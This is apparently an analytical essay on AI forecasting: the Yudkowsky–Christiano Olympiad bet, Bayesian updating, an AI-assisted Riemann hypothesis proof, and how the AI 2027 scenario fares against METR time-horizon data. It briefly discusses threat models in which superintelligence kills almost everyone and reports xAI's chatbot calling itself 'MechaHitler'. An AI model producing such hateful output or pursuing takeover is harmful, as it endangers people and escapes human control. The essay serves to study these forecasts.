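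The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes much the same demand in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He asks what would falsify the hypothesis of AI catastrophe, and complains that its supporters mostly answer that nobody can prove it won't happen. The commentator David Shapiro, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, applies the saying to the claim that AI will probably kill everyone. Andreessen is right that the lack of a disproof is not evidence for a claim. But he also makes an extraordinary claim himself when he writes that AI may well be the best thing our civilisation has ever created.

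People who consider extinction an extraordinary claim can point to many earlier technologies that caused alarm and didn't destroy the world, although no one would have survived to record one that did. Yudkowsky compares superintelligence with first attempts at poorly understood engineering, which usually fail, so he considers safe success the extraordinary claim. None of the machines in either comparison was smarter than the people who built it. Counting possible outcomes doesn't help much either. Extinction is only one of many possible futures, which suggests a low starting probability. Yudkowsky and Soares think most goals an AI could have would lead to extinction, but that is one of the premises in dispute.

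Courts assign a burden of proof because they have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. Nobody has to reach a verdict on whether superintelligence would cause extinction, because a person can simply believe there is a 20% chance. But companies will either build it or not. *The statement IABIED is true* (the abbreviation is of the book's title) argues that extraordinary precautions don't require a 99% chance of extinction, only a chance that isn't negligible. S.K. similarly thinks that a 20% chance of genocide would be too high even if the other 80% were utopia. On this view, the book's call for a halt could be justified even if its near-certainty about extinction isn't.

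Yudkowsky and Soares would put the burden on whoever wants to build superintelligence. In their Newton example, aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and will destroy it if the delivery fails. A regulator would have to forbid the launch because of a tiny unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, and they concede that a real regulator probably wouldn't know to do so. Almost every successful theory has some small anomaly, so a regulator who rejected projects on those grounds would hardly ever approve anything. That rule makes sense only for projects that already seem to carry a substantial risk of killing everyone, and Barnett and colleagues don't think the book has shown that superintelligence is one.

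## AI in mathematics: how far a surprising result should change beliefs

In 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano published different forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI reached that level in July 2025, and sixteen months later a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Most forecasters had expected such famous problems to remain unsolved for much longer. A further argument is needed to treat progress in mathematics as evidence that superintelligence is close, as some people now do.

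### The bet and the dispute behind it

Christiano expected powerful AI to arrive gradually. He reasoned that before anyone builds AI that does a job brilliantly, companies will build AI that does it fairly well and earn a lot of money from it. Rapid economic growth should therefore come well before AI can take over. Yudkowsky expected the decisive abilities to appear more suddenly, with little effect on the economy beforehand.

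Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to turn their disagreement into a bet. Christiano offered a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the end of the world was near. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. They did at least give different probabilities on the Olympiad question.

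The bet covered the four contests from 2022 to 2025 and borrowed its rules from the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition for AI systems, which required developers to release their AI to the public before the contest. Yudkowsky, however, had forecast that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, but neither company had released its model. One reader of the bet thought Yudkowsky had come close without strictly winning, while another thought the capability plainly existed. Yudkowsky has the better claim, because he and Christiano disagreed about what AI would be able to do, not what companies would release. They had staked credibility instead of money, so the remaining question was how much more people should trust Yudkowsky.

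Christiano had proposed an answer in advance, treating the two forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%:

AI reaches gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, or 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favour

AI falls short: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.1, or 0.13 bits in Christiano's favour

Someone who began by trusting Yudkowsky and Christiano equally, at odds of 1 to 1, should now favor Yudkowsky at 2 to 1, or 67%. If AI had fallen short of gold, trust in Christiano would have risen from 50% to only 52%, because both men thought gold unlikely. Christiano would therefore have needed to win about eight such bets to offset losing this one.

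A commenter objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, given how little work either man had put into the question, and suggested raising it by about 5%. Christiano agreed that people could reasonably leave their opinions almost unchanged. Doubling is correct if the choice is between a forecaster who says 8% and one who says 16%. But people mostly want to know whether progress will be gradual or sudden, and neither view implies 8% or 16%. Christiano guessed that most deep learning researchers would give gold more than 16%, and they could do so without agreeing with Yudkowsky about anything else. If someone thought gold had a 30% chance under gradual progress and a 35% chance under sudden progress, the result would raise their probability of sudden progress from 50% to just 54%.

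Christiano also expected progress to be smooth and fairly slow, two claims that are easy to confuse. The Olympiad result is evidence against slow progress, but it is little evidence against smooth progress, because Google's AlphaProof system had already solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad. Someone who expected smooth but fast progress would have won the bet.

### A lucky set of problems

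Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about what AI could do, because the 2025 contest was a poor test. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where the hardest problems get 50. A typical Olympiad has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 the models solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25 and failed the one rated 50, a rating Chen has given to only two other problems since 2000.

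AI could already solve problems harder than those five. A Google model had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. So success on the easier five was only a small step forward, and failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. A problem rated 35 or 40 would have been far more informative. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because each model could submit only one answer per problem and still produced five proofs without a logical gap. Such reliability matters for other fields where people can recognise a good answer but no computer can check it.

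Christiano anticipated this kind of luck in 2022, when he warned that AI would get four attempts and that one unusually easy set of problems might be enough. He was therefore more confident in a companion forecast, which gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in one of the contests.

The same result could be worth one bit of evidence to Yudkowsky and almost nothing to Epoch AI because their assessments start from different dates. Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2022, before any of the progress had happened. By June 2025, most of the evidence had already come out in smaller results, and anyone who had followed them should have changed their mind before the medals.

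### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another, and the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) also gives medians of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving a chance of at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

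They answered in August and September 2025, just after the Olympiad, and drew opposite conclusions from it. Many of those with high forecasts cited the gold medals as a sign that rapid progress would continue. A mathematician who disagreed objected that Olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. In July 2025 another mathematician, Daniel Litt, had asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Litt added that the obstacles might be overcome soon, and that he was mainly warning against reading too much into recent progress.

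The panel's dates are also harder to interpret than they look, because the Clay Institute accepts a solution only after a suitable journal or other outlet has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally agree that it is correct. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone selected for accurate forecasts on short-run questions), explains these rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He was more optimistic than most largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

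An expert who knew about the two-year wait and gave 20% by 2030 was in effect predicting a 20% chance that a solution would be published by the end of 2028. Spread evenly, that is 6% or 7% a year. On 8 September 2026, within a year of the survey, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out.

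Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In a note published with the proof and quoted in International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not mastered some of the mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, Lean specialists confirmed that it was correct. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independently written checkers and made sure that it proved the original hypothesis without extra assumptions. Mathematicians therefore know that the result is true, although no one yet understands the whole proof.

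The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised even forecasters who had seen Navier–Stokes solved. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. His miss alone is only weak evidence of poor judgement. The superforecasters' error in the same direction adds little independent evidence, because they and Tao probably made the same mistake about how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

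The panel's question may not have an official answer for years. The institute's president has said that its rules date from before AI, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. For AI's help to count as substantial, five mathematicians would have to agree that its part of the solution probably couldn't have been produced without it. That condition may be hard to meet for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. The forecasting site Metaculus's question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) instead requires an AI to operate independently. Alpöge's proof would fail that test, since he chose the direction of the work. If the panel's question resolves as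 yes by 2030, an expert who gave 50% will score 2.3 bits more than one who gave 10%.

### Patel's argument and Erdil's doubts

A week before Alpöge's announcement, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

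Patel argues from the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, where great persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields are enough to solve well-defined problems. If AI becomes equally good at AI research, it could make several years of progress in one, and the resulting systems would be better at everything else too.

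The philosopher Toby Ord objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that AI has shown little sign of asking deep questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, and they get little from a proof that nobody can follow, whereas a company that trains AI mainly wants a method that works.

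Cindy Wu made a more damaging objection on social media. She argued that researchers can improve a score quickly once they have one, but that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague aims into scores that an AI can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good scores already exist. For example, developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods developed for one task have often helped with many others. The transformer, for instance, was invented for translation but also proved good at generating images. His answer is reasonable for the early stages of training, but less convincing for abilities such as good judgement over a long project, where people don't agree on what to measure.

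Patel also has evidence that doesn't depend on mathematics. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. This supports his forecast more directly than any theorem does, because it concerns AI research itself. But a doubling is far short of several years of progress in one year. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the case against expecting much more. Ramez Naam had argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of AI research, and that each further improvement takes more money and computing power than the last.

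Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay and now works at Google DeepMind, has similar doubts. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil discussed whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of computer chips, fast enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence and put the chance at 10 to 20% over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. The other guest, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of such rapid self-improvement above 50%. The two are not very far apart in terms of evidence, since moving from 20% to 50% takes two bits. Both agreed that even a chance as low as Erdil's justifies serious preparation.

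### From theorems to everything else

Patel had once made a bolder inference from mathematics. About three years before AI solved Navier–Stokes, he asked Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would be AGI. Sanderson said that it would be one more benchmark. In a later interview, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel concedes that Sanderson was right, because AI had improved in general by the time it won gold, but not suddenly. He also admits that a model that can solve Millennium problems still can't work as his video editor.

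*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* offers an explanation for AI's lead in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, so developers can let an AI attempt millions of problems and reward it for each success. Board games and video games also provide automatic feedback, and researchers needed relatively little effort to build AI that beat every human player at them. If this explanation is right, we should expect AI to be far ahead in mathematics whether or not it will soon catch up in other fields.

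Litt takes a different view in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. He thought the main obstacle to AI doing good mathematical research, as in any other work, was that it couldn't manage tasks that take a person months. On that view, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a sign that AI is overcoming an obstacle it faces everywhere. Alpöge's account doesn't fully fit either view. The project took weeks of sustained work, as Litt's view requires, but a person steered it and a computer could check the result.

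The disagreement affects how much the proof should change a forecast. Someone might give a 20% chance that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. If they thought a proof by the end of 2026 had a 30% chance in that case and a 10% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the proof should raise their 20% to 43%. If they expected AI to advance faster in mathematics than in other fields, they might have given the proof a 20% chance even without broad progress. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the proof should raise their 20% to 27%.

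Science shows why quick checking may matter so much. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao recalls Johannes Kepler's beautiful but wrong idea that he could explain the distances between the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits. Copernicus's theory of the solar system was better than Ptolemy's, but its circular orbits fitted the observations less accurately. An AI rewarded for accurate predictions would have learned to prefer Ptolemy's. Scientists needed decades or longer to find out which ideas were right. In the meantime, they kept the better ideas by using judgement that no one knows how to turn into a score.

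Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion from Alpöge's proof. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. But Bostrom was giving an example of a harmless-sounding goal, and did not predict that only a dangerous AI could prove the hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis may be harder than the theorems Yudkowsky had thought shallow patterns and search could reach, but nobody had said in advance where that limit lay.

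Work with slow or disputed feedback would be a better test. If AI learned to edit Patel's videos to his satisfaction without special training in video editing, that would support his argument more than proving another famous theorem would. Erdil has also made predictions that people can check soon. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person.

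### Changes of mind that people can foresee

Many people, including Patel, changed their forecasts in November 2026. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that many of them seemed to be correcting an earlier failure to update. METR's findings agreed with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their own progress, so people who believed the companies had little reason to wait for METR before updating, and the findings were news only to people who suspected the companies of exaggerating.

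The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this habit in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He argued that someone who expects to be more worried about AI later, when it has become more capable, should be more worried now. The reason is a basic rule of probability:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The probability a person gives a hypothesis today, such as that AI will cause a catastrophe, has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose Maria gives catastrophe a 5% chance. She thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be doing most AI research by 2030, and if she saw this, she would raise her 5% to 30%. Even if she would otherwise lower it to 0%, her probability today should be at least 15%, which is half of 30%. To keep her 5%, she would have to decide that such AI is much less likely than she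 thought, or that seeing it should raise her probability by much less.

The rule allows people to expect a change in one direction, as long as a less likely but larger change in the other direction balances it. In 2022, someone who trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally would have given Olympiad gold a 12% chance. They would therefore have had an 88% chance of coming to trust Christiano slightly more and a 12% chance of coming to trust Yudkowsky a lot more. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out exactly, so the person had no reason to change their view before the result.

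Patel may therefore have done nothing wrong. If he thought early in 2026 that AI was very unlikely to solve a Millennium problem that year, most of his change of mind had to come after the result. An expert who in 2025 already saw an even chance that AI would solve one by 2030, and who knew that a solution would bring their forecast for superintelligence forward, should have made about half of that change then. By the same rule, someone who is confident that AI will keep behaving well until 2030, and who would find this reassuring, should already be somewhat reassured.

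None of this applies when a person expects to change their mind unreasonably. If Maria thinks frightening headlines in 2028 will alarm her more than the facts justify, that is no reason for her to be alarmed today. Carlsmith was more concerned about the opposite mistake, where people accept an argument about future AI in the abstract but don't take it seriously until they can see the AI.

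## AI 2027: grading a detailed scenario while it is still unfolding

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and his co-authors include the superforecaster Eli Lifland. The story includes numbers that readers can check along the way. Most people who forecast advanced AI give little more than a date, so years can pass before anyone learns whether they are on track.

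The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. Its agents are clumsy in 2025. By March 2027 it is using AI that programs better than its best engineers, and over the rest of that year this AI helps build superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and the AI kills almost everyone, and another in which they slow down in time and people stay in control.

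The year in the title is earlier than the authors' average guess. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, although he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. Readers could treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. Astral Codex Ten also praised Kokotajlo's similar story from 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. This counts in Kokotajlo's favour, though the blog's author also worked on *AI 2027*.

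### From time horizons to a date

The forecast behind AI 2027 estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning AI that can do any programming task done by the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. It used two methods. One extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete until they seemed long enough to indicate a superhuman coder. The other estimated when AI would do about as well as possible on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, then added time for the remaining gaps between these tidy problems and real engineering, such as handling enormous programs and working toward goals without quick feedback.

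Another model covered the recursive self-improvement that would follow. If a step would take human researchers two years without AI, and AI makes them five times as fast, the step takes about five months, and the next may go even faster. In the scenario, AI already makes the leading company's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

The task lengths came from METR, which introduced its measure in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a range of software tasks, let an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes:

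P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI works. The AI may finish in minutes, or fail at something a person would find easy.

METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If it keeps doubling every D months, the wait until it reaches a target H is:

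months = D × log₂(H / h)

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. A working month of 167 hours was therefore 7.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours was 11 doublings away. The arrival date depends heavily on D:

| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | July 2029 | August 2031 |
| 5.5 months | August 2028 | March 2030 |
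| 4 months | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 3.6 months | June 2027 | June 2028 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the scenario, have changed their own forecasts in this way. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), they brought their dates forward by about a year and a half in April 2026, largely because they now put the doubling time at 4 months instead of 5.5. The latest coding agents had also impressed them. The table's columns matter as much as its rows, since nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder.

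### Several curves through the same points

The table assumes a constant doubling time. *AI 2027* gave a large share of its probability to a curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Later doublings might well be easier, because a person who can manage a month-long project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one.

If the first doubling takes five months, five doublings take 25 months at a constant rate and 20.5 months on the accelerating curve. With noisy data, it would be hard to tell the curves apart by then. Twenty doublings take 100 months at a constant rate and only 44 on the accelerating curve, which reaches an infinite horizon after 50 months.

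In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline model. titotal objected that a curve of this kind reaches almost any target within a few years, however weak AI is today. Several curves also fit METR's few data points and then diverge, so the data could not justify choosing the one that gave an early date. titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected parts of the model, but he still thought that accelerating growth was plausible and that a rough explicit model was better than an unstated hunch.

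Both had a point. Titotal could find the mistakes because the model was explicit, which a hunch is not. But the argument for accelerating growth rests on intuitions about how skills build on one another, and the graph made it look as though it came from data. Lifland had partly allowed for such problems by putting his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain errors he hadn't found.

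The group's replacement model, described in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The replacement is still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the replacement has 33 parameters, and that the one governing how fast the doublings speed up can move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which reduces the risk of overfitting, but it can still be wrong about what happens when AI does the research.

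Growth could also slow down. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent burst to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't do that once it is a large part.

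### The authors' scorecard

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. For each numerical prediction, the project estimated a pace, with 1 meaning that the world was on schedule and 0.5 that it was moving half as fast. Overall, it estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

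| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year by late 2025. | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025. | OpenAI reached this in October. |
| Agents are impressive but unreliable, and struggle to find wide use. | Broadly right |
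| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. | The authors estimated a lead of zero to two months. |
| Nothing as extreme as the chatbot scandals of 2023 and 2024 happens unprompted. | Unclear, because xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting. |

To turn the pace into a forecast, the authors stretched the calendar from the date of publication:

new date = 2025.25 + (date in the story − 2025.25) / pace

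AI 2027 places the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027. At 0.65 times that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. An expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff moved the period further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. That is a sensible reason, but a grader who can choose between 65% and 84% after seeing the results has a lot of freedom.

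A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. Progress on the measure that matters most to the story, how much AI speeds up AI research, had reached only 17% of the predicted pace. An AI 2027 author replied that revenue, also a real-world measure, had since overtaken the prediction.

In August the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027 again and put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The grade may have risen partly because the project had dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also reported clear misses. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened. The worst numerical miss was on how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The project's members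 wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. Forecasters who grade themselves will nearly always doubt a measure more readily after a miss than after a hit.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose forecasters had contributed to the original timeline work, was more sceptical and had expected superhuman coders only in 2032. In April 2026 it found many of the story's details alarmingly close to reality. In the story, AI trained to program becomes good at hacking as a side effect. Anthropic reported the same of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious unknown flaws in widely used software. Other parallels are looser. In the story, companies sideline employees who sympathise with AI safety, which FutureSearch compared to the Pentagon designating all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Matching events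 this loosely would produce parallels with almost any story about AI and governments. FutureSearch admitted that a story is hard to score, and moved its own forecast by only one year, to 2031.

### What the early hits show about 2027

If *AI 2027* did fairly well on 2025, how much that should raise our trust in its forecasts for 2027 depends on what people with other theories expected for 2025. A survey by the website AI Digest gives some evidence of those expectations. Around the turn of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast benchmark scores and other measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the outcomes in an analysis written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

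The median forecasts of test scores were good. Forecasters expected the best model to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on a cybersecurity test. They were less accurate about effects in the wider world, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

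Forecasters who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored only slightly worse than those who expected it later, and the difference could easily be chance. This is the most important finding for *AI 2027*. Epoch AI explains that people can agree about benchmarks while disagreeing about what they mean. Lifland and Erdil, for example, disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, mainly because Erdil thinks test scores are weaker evidence of how close it is.

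So the likelihood ratio from an accurate forecast of 2025 is close to 1. Suppose a typical hit was 60% likely if the scenario is right about 2027 and 50% likely if AI will take decades longer. Each hit then multiplies the scenario's odds by 1.2. Ten independent hits would multiply them by about 6, but these hits are not independent, because rapid progress in training models explains most of them. The hits mainly support the claim that existing trends would continue through 2025. Many theories allow for that, and simple extrapolation of trends has beaten experts on some AI questions. Almost nothing in 2025 could test the distinctive claim of *AI 2027*, which is that AI will soon make AI research many times faster.

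The scenario's detail is also a problem. As with the seven premises of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each added claim can only lower the chance that all of them are true, yet the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. Lifland accepts the point about probability, and in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) he discusses why any one specific detail of the scenario is unlikely. The fact that Chinese AI projects haven't merged is therefore weak evidence against the main claim, which doesn't depend on a merger. A correct detail about the Pentagon is likewise weak evidence for the main claim.

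### A measure that is wearing out

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which put the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months, half the March 2025 figure of seven months. The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At the earlier rate, the horizon would have grown from one hour in March 2025 to only about 7 hours.

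These abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR needs tasks that current models fail, and those now take people days or weeks, so timing people on them is expensive. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes the result for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

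Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how risky it is to grade a prediction early. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came out weeks later, and by March Cotra thought the forecast looked much too low. METR's latest figure is 27 hours, so the forecast now looks rather good, although the new set of tasks makes the comparison imperfect.

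Even a precise time horizon might not show what AI can do at work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR agrees about the tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls them "cleaner" than paid work and reports that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The November update therefore added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

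Companies have begun to publish data from real work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates suggest a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He says the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than a hundred times too high for real research.

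An 80% threshold is hard to meet on messy work. If one task in six fails because the instructions were ambiguous, success can't get much above 80% even on very short tasks. Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for this, but a small error in the adjustment would change the result a lot. His criticism is still serious, because the scenario depends on AI that can do AI research, and that work resembles OpenAI's internal tasks more than METR's clean ones. *AI 2027* assumed some gap between test tasks and real ones, and a constant gap would only delay its dates. At a doubling time of four months, even a hundredfold gap would delay them by little more than two years. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that the horizon measures the wrong thing.

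### The revision of November 2026

By August the AI Futures Project had itself concluded that the time horizon was a poor guide, because it was unclear how long a horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. It added two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo said this made him somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

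Less than three months later, METR reported on its visit to Anthropic, and the authors changed their minds again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was making Anthropic progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The speedup put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure on which the scenario had done worst in February.

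All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They say AI will have reached this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's view |
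|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median of 2028 for AI that rapidly improves itself |
| January 2026 | Median of late 2029 for full automation of coding |
| April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 for full automation of coding |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 |

Good forecasters move their dates in both directions as the evidence changes, and AI Futures Project reminded readers in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had promised to do so. But the last move was large enough to show that the earlier agreement between methods had established little. Lifland and colleagues again list several methods that point to roughly the same date, from early 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so they would be wrong together if those were misleading.

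METR estimates that Anthropic's total speedup, including the part not due to AI, is a factor of about 2, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real gain, and that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow. METR is sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't easily settle this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

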